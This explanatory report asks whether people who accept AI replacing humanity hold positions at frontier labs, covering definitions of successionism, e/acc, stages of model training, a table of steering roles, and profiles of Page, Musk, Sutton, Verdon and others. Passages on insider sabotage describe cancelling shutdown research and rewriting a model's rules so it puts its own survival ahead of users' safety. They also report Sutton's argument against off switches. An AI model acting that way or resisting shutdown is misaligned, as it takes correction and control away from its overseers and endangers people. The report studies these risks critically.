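# Whether people who favour AI succession hold positions that can steer frontier AI development

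## What successionism means and what counts as steering a lab

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of life, even if humans die out. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used the name in an October 2024 essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, but the idea is older. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that proposals to let AI succeed humanity have gradually gained momentum in recent years, though its only evidence is an article by the journalist Sigal Samuel.

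A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Successionists who owned, ran, staffed or funded such a company might be able to make its models reflect their private views about humanity's future. Whether any of them can is a factual question that progress in AI safety research does not settle.

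Much of that research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. An aligned system would protect humanity only if the people who set its goals wanted it to. Critch describes what might happen once AI can do every kind of human work. Companies could expand what he calls the machine economy (mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing, freight) until it needed neither human workers nor human customers, while farming, health care and education declined. This would require a minority of people who tolerate the process and gain power as it advances, until they die too. The machines could obey their instructions throughout, and better obedience would make each step run more smoothly.

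Successionists' influence over a lab matters most if alignment succeeds. If nobody can control an AI system, its makers' wishes have little effect once it is running, and it could replace humans even if they didn't want it to. Successionists could still affect the outcome earlier, because some of them think it is wrong to align AI with human values at all. A research director who believed that would have little reason to fund alignment work.

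### Three definitions

Critch's definition covers anyone who foresees that AI will lead to human extinction during our lifetimes and accepts it. His list of motives begins with people who need no theory to accept extinction, such as the egoist who expects to die someday anyway and cares more about personal goals, and the shortsighted person focused on a near-term reward. Critch compares them to tobacco and oil executives. Others hate humanity, think its loss is justified by a transhumanist future in which technology remakes the human body and mind, love an AI partner, or regard AI systems as humanity's children. He adds that people with these different motives can work together without even saying which motive is theirs. Because the definition requires only that a person accept extinction, it includes some people who probably wouldn't say they had an ideology.

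Samuel instead defines successionists by what they believe. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she describes them as people who think AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and might become morally superior, and who conclude that humans should hand over the world even if that means extinction. This definition excludes the tobacco-style egoist. She dates the idea's rise among technologists to the past decade, citing Google co-founder Larry Page's 2015 accusation that Musk was guilty of "speciesism". Samuel also distinguishes successionists from two related groups. Transhumanists want to keep some version of humanity going through life extension, enhancement and eventually copying minds into computers ("uploading"), while posthumanists want descendants that move beyond humanity altogether.

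The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the term "AI successionism" because readers who hear only about AI successionists will take their opponents for defenders of humanity as it exists. Some people in Silicon Valley would build autonomous superintelligences from scratch and let them displace humanity. Many more, Torres argues, want an obedient superintelligence that will turn people like themselves into enhanced or digital beings, and expect those beings to take over from the biological species. Torres calls both camps "pro-extinctionist" and says they disagree about which kind of successor is best.

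An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab wants aligned AI to make uploading possible. She expects to upload herself around 2050. She also expects people who stay biological to die out soon afterwards, and does not mind that.

- Under Critch's definition she is a successionist, of the type he calls sacrificial transhumanist.
- Under Samuel's she is a transhumanist or posthumanist, since she wants AI to serve her and does not regard it as an heir.
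- Torres would agree that she is no AI successionist, and would call her a pro-extinctionist all the same.

If she expects biological people to take three hundred years to die out, she no longer meets Critch's definition, but Torres's verdict stays the same. If she expects them to live on safely alongside uploaded people, she holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks coexistence would end in extinction anyway, because superior beings would have no reason to keep a useless species that uses up resources.

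That last step makes Torres's category too broad for judging individuals. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Neither man was calling for anyone's extinction. Torres links their statements to extinction by predicting what posthumans would do, and someone who rejects that prediction is not endorsing extinction. The warning about undercounting is still sound, because a count of people who want AI itself to take over will miss colleagues who would not mind the end of the biological species as long as their own uploaded minds outlived it.

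The broad wording at the top of this section suits a question about companies better than any of the three. It omits Critch's time limit, which doesn't affect what a person would do at work, and it includes acceptance as well as Samuel's enthusiasm. The uploading engineer is still a borderline case, because an uploaded human is not obviously an AI.

### Effective accelerationism

Successionism is often mentioned alongside effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began in 2022 and wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Based Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement of the movement's views, argues from thermodynamics that physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and convert it into entropy. On this view, life does this well, intelligent life does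 it better, and a market economy is itself a kind of intelligence that seeks out and uses energy. The text concludes that people should speed the process up and regulators should keep out of its way. It describes this as following the "will of the universe" and professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life.

A reader can accept the physics and still reject the conclusion, because what the universe tends towards implies nothing about what people should help bring about. One commenter on the text imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer because the patient's death would return nutrients to the ecosystem.

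E/acc overlaps with successionism but is not the same thing. Its founding notes describe only "parts of e/acc" as post-humanist, and many people adopted the label for other reasons. *the slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) describes a crowd of software founders, far-right exhibitionists and venture capitalists whose common theme was rebellion, and judges the movement mostly dead by 2026. An "e/acc" in an old social media profile is decent evidence that the person favoured rapid technological development, but poor evidence of their view on human extinction.

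### From predicting replacement to acting for it

A person may predict that AI will replace humanity, be resigned to it, accept it, want it, or act to bring it about. Public debate tends to treat these attitudes as the same, but they have very different consequences inside a lab.

People who expect AI to replace humanity do not necessarily want it to. Critch, for example, thinks humanity will probably not survive the development of AI, and he co-founded a health-care company partly to make that outcome less likely.

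Resignation is harder to recognise. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big labs. He foresaw humanity being permanently disempowered under a hopefully benevolent AI. He told her "It's not my preferred outcome", but he was more afraid that everyone might die. This outcome is often called handover, in which humans survive but AI decides where civilisation goes. Many who favour it do so because they want people to live. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found his attitude alarmingly common and successionism apparently uncommon. Her impressions come from conversations, so they show that such people exist but give little idea of how many there are.

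Samuel heard an example of acceptance over drinks after a New York symposium in September 2025. A researcher from a major AI company told her it would be all right if humans did not survive, because the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human text. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Other people's acceptance is conditional. The essay *Should The Future Be Human?*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes its author as "more willing" to accept AI successors if they were clearly distinct individuals, and also considers whether they would be conscious and care about art and philosophy. This does not commit the author to accepting them. Conditional views are also hard to classify in advance, because the person's answer depends on what the AI turns out to be like.

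Wanting replacement is a stronger position. Dan Faggella, the market researcher who organised the New York symposium, argues for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that humanity should want it to take over. In his speech he compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether something else might carry it better. A person can want this outcome and still abhor most ways of reaching it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some successionists, citing Faggella, explicitly oppose human torment and destruction while remaining open to replacement.

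Actions in support of AI succession can range from lawful activity to violence. Lawful actions include giving talks, founding companies and, as with the Way of the Future in 2015, trying to start a religion devoted to an AI godhead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which the wish to destroy humanity becomes common. One motive it gives is a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans and is free of their flaws. This scenario is not evidence that anyone at a lab has such a plan.

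People can also move along this scale. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests a psychological reason why AI builders might. In his account, people who help build a technology that might be catastrophic, but who want to be on the right side of history, feel a tension. Most relieve it by telling themselves that it is better for the good guys to build it, or that the risk is not that high. Less often, they decide that replacing humanity would be no tragedy, and talk of humanity's failings makes that easier. The account is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about motives, and it would be hard to tell whether someone had changed their view this way or had been sincerely persuaded.

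Short public remarks rarely show where on the scale a speaker stands. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also took the post to be about a successor species. Musk did call the outcome a success rather than merely predict it, but he left open whether any humans would still be alive.

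### How a lab makes a model

The changes a successionist could make to a model depend on which stage of its development they work on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these stages overlap and repeat, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones.

To build a model, teams first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and sometimes take out dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the model learns to predict this material as the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Pre-training uses so much computing power that a lab cannot casually repeat it.

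The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for behaviour they like, using scores from human graders or other AI models. Labs write down what they are aiming for in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Most of what users experience as a model's character comes from post-training.

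Testers next check what the model can do and whether it deceives, helps with weapons or evades oversight. Executives then decide whether to release it. On release, engineers usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. They can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. The lab then monitors how people use the model and issues updates.

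### Who can change it

A steering position is a role whose holder can change which AI systems a lab builds, how they are trained, what safety standard they must meet, or whether they are released. Some of these roles are outside the lab.

| Position | What the holder can decide | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Owner with voting control | Who sits on the board and runs the company; what the company is for | Law, founding agreements, staff who can leave |
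| Executive | Budgets, senior hires, safety standards, release dates | The board, regulators, competitors |
| Research lead | Which methods get computing time; what training rewards | Executives, results that colleagues can check |
| Author of the behavioural rules | What the model should value and refuse, and how it should treat people | Co-authors, sign-off, how well training makes the rules stick |
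| Engineer | Code, data filters, reward settings, system prompts | Access controls, code review, testing |
| Investor | Whether to supply money, and on what terms | Often no vote on products |
| Supplier | Who gets chips or data-centre space, when and at what price | Contracts, rival suppliers |

The positions differ in what they steer as much as in how strongly they steer it. Investors and suppliers mostly affect the pace of development. A chip company, for example, can let a lab train a bigger model sooner, but it doesn't decide what that model values. The person who writes the model's behavioural rules has a great deal of influence over its character but almost none over pace. Engineers have little formal authority over pace or character, but they work directly on the files that determine both.

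When an engineer makes a change, we therefore need to ask whether anyone approved it, a question that seldom arises with an owner. Influence is sanctioned when people exercise it through authority the company has given them, as when an executive cuts the alignment budget. It is unauthorised when they change a system or a decision without the approval the company requires. Every insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to a lab's systems or decisions, has some opportunity for unauthorised influence. Far fewer people have sanctioned influence, but code review and access controls do little to prevent its misuse because the person exercising it is following the rules.

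### What a "yes" would need

To show that successionists can steer frontier AI, one would have to find people who both accept or favour AI succession and hold a position from which they can steer a lab. Teslo's engineer, who is only resigned to succession, would not qualify however senior he was. Nor would a philosopher who longs for a worthy successor but has no tie to any lab, since he can persuade people but cannot alter a training run.

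The person must also be free to act on the attitude. An executive who privately accepts human extinction still answers to a board, to customers who want a helpful product and to colleagues who want humanity to survive. Many such people might act just as they would without the attitude.

Finally, the effect has to last. A rewritten system prompt stays in place only until a colleague notices and restores the old one, but a change made in post-training stays in the weights for as long as the lab uses that model, unless further training removes it. The change can also carry over to the next model if the lab trains that model on the first one's output.

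## What owners, executives and leading scientists have said

Few people with authority over a frontier lab have said publicly whether AI should replace humanity. The best-known remark is Larry Page's, which the public knows only from other people's recollections.

### Larry Page

In July 2015 Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, argued about AI with Elon Musk, his friend of more than a decade, in front of other guests at Musk's 44th birthday party in California's Napa Valley. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the argument for the New York Times in *Ego, fear and money*. In their account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. Page insisted that his digital utopia was worth pursuing and called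 Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. The reporters spoke to two people who had been at the party but did not attribute any particular line to either.

Musk gave a harsher account under oath in April 2026. He was suing OpenAI and his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, whom he accused of abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), he testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

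A third account comes from Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who described the party in his book *Life 3.0*. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Landymore writes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Tegmark recalled Page arguing that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

Of these three witnesses, only Musk says Page accepted that everyone might die. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* comes close, saying that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". But Musk had reasons to remember the conversation in a way that was unfavourable to Page. He used it to explain to the jury why he had wanted OpenAI to be the opposite of Google, and the friendship had ended badly. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after he hired the researcher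 Ilya Sutskever away from Google. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but it did not need to decide what Page had said eleven years earlier.

Even the date of the quarrel is uncertain. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, places it at a birthday celebration in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). The two men may well have had the same argument more than once. Still, the exact wording of a late-night conversation is weak evidence of what someone believes.

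Page's own recorded words suggest that he did care whether humans survived. In 2014 he told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted "to go to Mars, to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal". He may simply have been praising a friend. Page seems to have wanted digital life to flourish and to have thought Musk too attached to his own species. The evidence that he also accepted human extinction is mostly Musk's word, which is not enough to call him a successionist.

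Page's power over a frontier lab is much better documented. At the time of the quarrel he ran Google, which had already bought DeepMind after he saw one of its systems play Atari games. He no longer has an executive job, but he sits on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as an employee director on a salary of $1 a year, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). He also owns unlisted shares that carry ten votes each. In April 2026 these gave him 27.4% of all votes in the company, and his co-founder Sergey Brin had 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

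Page and Brin together can elect every director and defeat any proposal from outside shareholders, though Page cannot win a shareholder vote alone. In June 2026 outside shareholders put forward ten proposals, including one to add AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit committee, and all ten failed. A proposal to give every share one vote got 31%, but would have got an estimated 96% without the ten-vote shares.

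That power gives only indirect control over AI training. If Page wanted to use it to stop Google DeepMind from working on ways to shut down a misbehaving model, he would first have to persuade Brin. The two of them would then have to persuade or replace the other directors, who would have to instruct or replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A founder could also telephone someone, which would leave no public trace. The voting record shows no sign that Page has tried either method. The board's executive committee, which consists of Page as chair, Brin and Pichai, did not meet in 2025.

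### Elon Musk

In the story of the party, Musk defends humanity, but his later remarks are harder to classify. On 3 August 2014 he wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader", this time without expressing hope that it wasn't. *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, sets the two posts side by side. On 5 October 2026, replying to an admirer who had pointed out that he was already talking about superintelligence in 2014, Musk called "propagating super intelligence to the stars" a great success condition for such a bootloader.

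Many readers took the October post as endorsing the replacement of humans. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, whose reaction Torres reproduces, wrote that Musk's "endgame is finally clear". Dean Ball of OpenAI noted that, within about a week of the post, Musk had also suggested that AI models are moral patients, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Together, the two remarks could support a successionist view, because if AI systems matter morally and their spread through space would be a success, a future without humans might still be good.

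The post can also be read as consolation, with Musk taking the role of bootloader as given and naming the best thing that could come of it. A parent with a fatal illness may count it a success to leave the children well provided for without welcoming the illness. Davis, writing about the 2025 post seven months before the October one, thought it read like the work of someone who had spent a decade looking for a way to keep humans in charge and had given up, but she also detected something like awe. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026) likewise describes the October post as an old warning recast by a man who still talks about the dangers.

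Two weeks later Musk explained himself at greater length in an interview with Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October. The Chinese technology site Huxiu published an edited translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"), so the substance is more reliable than the phrasing. Musk said that AI might still destroy humanity and that he had never denied it. He said no single person could stop the race, so he preferred taking part to watching. He did not think humans could go on giving orders to a system thousands or millions of times more capable than they were, but he said it might have no interest in ruling them. He compared its likely attitude to that of people who mark out a nature reserve for chimpanzees and let them live as they please.

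The interview makes consolation the more likely reading. In the future Musk describes, humans have lost control but are still alive, and he hopes they will stay alive. He is resigned to AI becoming the leading form of life, and perhaps excited by it, but he has not said human extinction would be acceptable.

Musk has also kept warning about AI in settings where doing so worked against him. On the witness stand in April, he said that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*) and described his brain-implant company, Neuralink, as an AI safety project that would bring about a symbiosis between humans and AI. He argued that the only protection was to keep AI away from people trying to make money on it, but later had to acknowledge that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios, 2026, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony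 vs. OpenAI*). The judge remarked on the irony of his building a company "in the exact space" he thought so dangerous. The warnings did help his lawsuit, but he had been making them for years before it and repeated them after he lost.

Being resigned to losing control of AI can still affect what a lab does. In August 2026 Musk told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it matters who builds it first if nobody will be able to control it.

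Judging from the Isaacson interview, Musk seems to think a builder can shape an AI's character before losing control of it. He wants to train models to seek the truth and to be curious about the universe. His example of failure is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to deliver the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it resolves the conflict by killing them. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie. He relies on curiosity to keep humans alive, because he thinks a curious machine would find a living civilisation more interesting than a dead universe.

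Musk's theory of alignment, that an AI curious about humans will keep humanity alive, is doubtful because curiosity about a species is different from concern for its members. A biologist fascinated by beetles may pin them to a board, and an AI that found humans interesting might be satisfied with keeping a few thousand of them. Musk's beliefs matter whether or not he favours succession, because he owns a frontier lab and has the authority to train models on his theory.

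Few people at xAI are in a position to overrule Musk. SpaceX, which he runs, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued the lab at $250 billion. All eleven of his xAI co-founders had reportedly left by the end of March, including the heads of pre-training and of the reasoning team, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The explanations given concern products and management, and nothing suggests that they left over Musk's views on the future of humanity. Jimmy Ba reportedly resigned amid tensions over demands for better models, and Musk said that the company had not been "built right the first time around".

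The risk that staff will leave usually limits what an owner can do. That limit was weaker at xAI, where Musk carried on and rebuilt the company after the senior researchers left. He told Isaacson that he keeps voting control of his most important companies so that investors looking for quick returns cannot divert long and risky projects. The same control would let him continue a bad project even if investors had good reasons to object.

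### Richard Sutton

Richard Sutton has been far more direct than either of them. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In a 2015 talk, he asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", according to Obsolete. He has also called succession inevitable and advised people to "prepare for, but not fear" it, according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026).

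Sutton predicts that succession is inevitable and advises people not to resist it, but the prediction does not support the advice. Death is inevitable too, and most people sensibly resist it for as long as they can. He gave his reasons more clearly in a 2025 interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Landymore's article on "top AI industry figures" quotes. Sutton compared making an AI to having a child. He argued that parents would not want a button that turned their child off whenever it did something wrong, yet people discussing AI assume they should be able to control it. He sees nothing sacred about humanity's biological form, and he pointed out that most species go extinct. He called humans "the most interesting part of the universe right now", but said that might change. If humanity were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK"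 for humanity to end.

By succession, Sutton seems to mean something like a family handing over to its next generation. The comparison doesn't fully support his conclusions. Parents give up control only after years of trying to raise a decent person, and alignment researchers are asking for roughly that kind of time with AI. Parents also expect their children to outlive them, which is very different from expecting their children to kill them. Sutton did raise the possibility of AI killing people in his 2015 talk, although he put it as a question.

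He would accept extinction on the condition that it made the universe better, and someone could agree with that and still think it never would. Even so, he says that replacement would be acceptable on those terms and that nobody should resist it, which makes him a successionist. He is the only person discussed here who clearly is one.

Of these people, Sutton also has the least authority over a frontier lab. DeepMind hired him in 2017, two years after the talk, to help lead a new research office in Edmonton, so his opinions evidently did not rule him out. He had left DeepMind by the time of his 2023 remarks, and that September he joined Keen Technologies, a small AI company founded by the video-game programmer John Carmack. Landymore, who is critical of Sutton's views, acknowledges that he does not make the decisions at the big technology companies or design their models.

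Sutton's scientific influence is enormous, but it does not give him authority over what labs do. Every frontier lab uses reinforcement learning in post-training, and they can do so without adopting his philosophy. Engineers can use it to reward a model for accepting correction and allowing people to shut it down, which is the kind of control Sutton questions. He might have more effect by persuading people. A research lead who came to share his opinion of off switches could decide that work on them was a waste of computing time, and colleagues might see only an ordinary disagreement about priorities.

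### Sam Altman and Dario Amodei

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have the authority that Sutton lacks. Torres concedes that Altman does not appear to want AI itself to take over. The charge that both men's plans would still end in humanity's replacement is based on Altman's claim that people must merge with machines to survive and on Amodei's remark about uploads.

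Torres also reports that Altman signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Torres cites Amodei too, who has written that a century of medical progress compressed into a few years might greatly lengthen human life, and might make it possible to raise human intelligence or alter human biology radically. Amodei also said that uploads carry risks.

None of this shows that either man wants a posthuman species to replace the biological one. Their statements concern only how people might change themselves. Amodei writes about humanity transcending its limits, which implies that humanity still exists afterwards. Altman's arrangement with Nectome concerns what happens to his own brain after his death. Many people have paid to have their bodies frozen in the hope of revival without wishing harm to others.

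Talk of merging with machines is also weak evidence that someone wants AI to replace humans. At the 2015 party, Page enthusiastically predicted such a merger. Musk was appalled by Page's vision, yet he founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers and calls the result AI safety. Counting everyone who hopes for a merger as a supporter of replacement would include Musk, whom Page accused of caring too much about humans.

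Torres has better grounds for worry about people who refuse to merge or cannot afford to, whom Altman's argument leaves out. If merging is the only way to survive, they presumably do not survive. Altman's claim is a prediction, and he may regret it as much as anyone, but the head of a company building the technology could reasonably be asked what he intends for those people. Musk's comparison with the nature reserve shows that a dominant species can tolerate a useless one, which counts against Torres's view that posthumans would have no reason to keep biological humans. But the comparison also gives grounds for worry, because chimpanzees are endangered.

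If either man did favour replacement, he would be well placed to act on it. In November 2023 members of OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman because they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. After five days they gave way to investors and to employees who threatened to leave with him, as Metz and colleagues describe. Years earlier, Amodei and other researchers, unhappy with OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, had asked the board to push Altman out. When that failed, they left to found Anthropic, where Amodei now shares control with his co-founders and a trust. So a chief executive can survive the disapproval of a board whose job is to restrain him, at least when the staff and investors support him. But he depends on that support, and employees who backed Altman because they expected a good future for themselves might not back a plan that would lead to their own extinction.

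### Leaders who want humans to stay in control

Other founders have said that people should stay in charge of AI, and some gave up money to make that more likely. When Demis Hassabis and his two co-founders sold DeepMind, they insisted that no military use its technology and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AI as general as the human mind. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered more money than Google but refused the conditions, so the founders sold to Google for $650 million.

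The people who sold DeepMind to Google had hoped to keep powerful AI under independent oversight, but the ethics board did not guarantee this. The board first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room at SpaceX, about a month after the party in Napa, and Musk attended. He had invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, but had no further say in the company after Google bought all of it. Final authority over DeepMind lay with Google, whose chief executive, Page, by several accounts thought digital life was the natural next step.

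Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in building a technology whose dangers worried him, because the goal was "to mitigate the downsides". He later went to Microsoft, where in November 2025 he called for a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people and remain under their control. This is as clear a rejection of succession as any technology executive has made, but it is also what customers and governments would like to hear from a company that sells AI. It is therefore weaker evidence of his views than Hassabis's choice of buyer is of Hassabis's views.

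### How far to trust public statements

Public remarks about the end of humanity are easy to misread. Some speakers want attention, and such remarks can attract it on social media. Musk's October post had more than five million views. Others are trying to accept an outcome they think they cannot prevent. People who do favour succession have good reason to keep quiet. xAI parted with an employee, Michael Druggan, after he posted his opinions about AI and humanity's future. The journalist Sigal Samuel could attend the New York symposium on worthy successors only if she agreed to name nobody except the keynote speakers.

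These pressures are strongest at the top. An executive who called human extinction acceptable could quickly face trouble from customers, staff and regulators, while a famous professor who said so would face milder consequences, such as angry letters. Unsurprisingly, Sutton has been the frankest, and the views of Page, who holds more than a quarter of Alphabet's votes, are known mainly from an old quarrel. People who rise to run a lab may seldom hold such views, or they may equally have learned not to mention them, and their public statements would look the same in both cases.

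Decisions are harder to fake than opinions because they take money or time and other people have to carry them out. An owner who wanted AI to succeed humanity might cancel work on shutting models down, refuse to fund alignment, or rewrite a model's rules so that it put its own survival ahead of its users' safety. Colleagues would notice some of those choices but might not know the motive, since an owner who only wanted to beat a competitor could make the same choices.

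## Investors and suppliers with successionist sympathies

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, has described a future beyond humanity more openly than any frontier lab's chief executive, and he runs a company that hopes to supply chips to the AI industry. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, both much richer than Verdon, have publicly embraced his movement. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, which gives e/acc a financial link to a frontier lab, but Andreessen wants the human population to grow rather than disappear.

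### Guillaume Verdon and Extropic

Verdon counts himself among e/acc's post-humanists. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* he argues that consciousness must be "transduced" to non-biological materials to spread to the stars, and that working directly on the technology is one of the best ways to help. When asked on Twitter in December 2022 whether the consciousness e/acc wants to preserve could be non-human, he said yes and added that he was "personally working on transducing the light of consciousness to inorganic matter". Émile Torres reproduces the exchange in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*.

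In his notes, Verdon also dismisses the worry that humanity's successors might be intelligent but feel nothing. He argues that such "zombies" would lose the evolutionary competition to conscious minds. He gives no evidence for this, and bacteria have competed successfully for billions of years without any sign of consciousness. If he is wrong, e/acc could help to fill the galaxy with machines that are not conscious.

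Guillaume Verdon sounded milder when Lex Fridman asked him directly whether he feared that AI would replace humans. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said humans would most likely augment themselves with AI, and he expected these augmented humans to coexist with AI that has no biological basis. He also spoke of a responsibility to the larger number of future humans that a bigger civilisation could support. Fridman raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over people and could drive people extinct. Verdon replied that the market already selects for AI that is useful to humans, much as people bred wolves into dogs.

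The comparison with dogs works only while humans do the selecting. In Critch's machine economy, which no longer needs human customers, usefulness to people would stop mattering. Verdon told Fridman that the world will converge on whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest, and that it was not clear to him that AI alone would beat humans working with AI. His hopes for humans therefore depend on a guess about which would grow faster, and if he guessed wrong, his principles would give him little reason to object to AI replacing humans.

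Verdon can fairly be described as having successionist sympathies. He wants intelligence to leave biology behind and expects some other form of life to settle space, so he meets most of the definition of a successionist. But he has not said that human extinction would be acceptable, and he predicts coexistence.

E/acc grew out of an anonymous Twitter account and some online essays, and the movement itself cost almost nothing. Verdon told Fridman that he left his job at Alphabet, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics chips. Investors funded his company, Extropic, which he founded in 2022. The first announced round, in December 2023, raised $14.1 million and was led by Steve Jang's firm Kindred Ventures. Extropic (2023) named individual backers including Tan, the investor Balaji Srinivasan, and Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang of the AI company Cohere.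 Extropic's *Thermodynamic PIONEERS*, a list of selected investors and advisers, also includes Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind.

Backing Extropic is poor evidence of a person's views on human extinction. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress random jitter in their transistors. Extropic's chips use that jitter to draw samples from probability distributions, which many AI programs need to do anyway, and this could save a great deal of electricity. An investor can want cheaper computing without caring about Verdon's wider views, and this apparently applies to the US government. On 29 July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, more than five times the 2023 round. The letter is not binding, and the money depends on further negotiation and technical milestones. In return the department would get a minority stake without control,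 according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*.

Extropic has a working prototype, the X0, and plans to use the federal money to bring the first clusters of its production chip, the Z1, online. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) reports energy savings of more than a hundredfold over graphics chips for a family of models resembling the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The same post describes the company's goal as building "the ultimate physical substrate for intelligence", which fits Verdon's remark about inorganic matter.

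Extropic, a chip start-up, does not train any of the most capable models, write their behavioural rules or decide when to release them. Like other suppliers, it could mostly affect the pace of development, and a lab could even use the electricity saved by the Z1 to run safety tests. Verdon could refuse to sell to a lab he disliked, but the lab would keep using its current graphics chips.

### Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan

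Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) ends with a list of more than fifty "patron saints" in place of endnotes. Verdon is listed first, under his pseudonym, and his anonymous co-founder, bayeslord, is second. The list also includes Nick Land, the philosopher who wrote accelerationism's founding text and whose phrase "techno-capital machine" Andreessen borrows. Andreessen probably knew about Verdon's post-humanism when he drew up the list. Seven months earlier, in a Twitter conversation with Andreessen, Verdon had said that he came to the movement with a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023; "pmarca" is Andreessen).

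But the list also includes Adam Smith, Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt, and nobody could agree with all of them. Andreessen himself argues for speed. He calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and says that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, are a form of murder. But he disagrees with Verdon about humanity's place. He insists that people will always be the masters of technology, names depopulation among his enemies, and thinks the world's population could easily grow to 50 billion and then spread to other planets.

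Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, has used the e/acc label and invested in Verdon's company. He has denied that the label means replacing people with robots. In a post that Torres quotes, he promised "more humans, more prosperity, but also more AIs".

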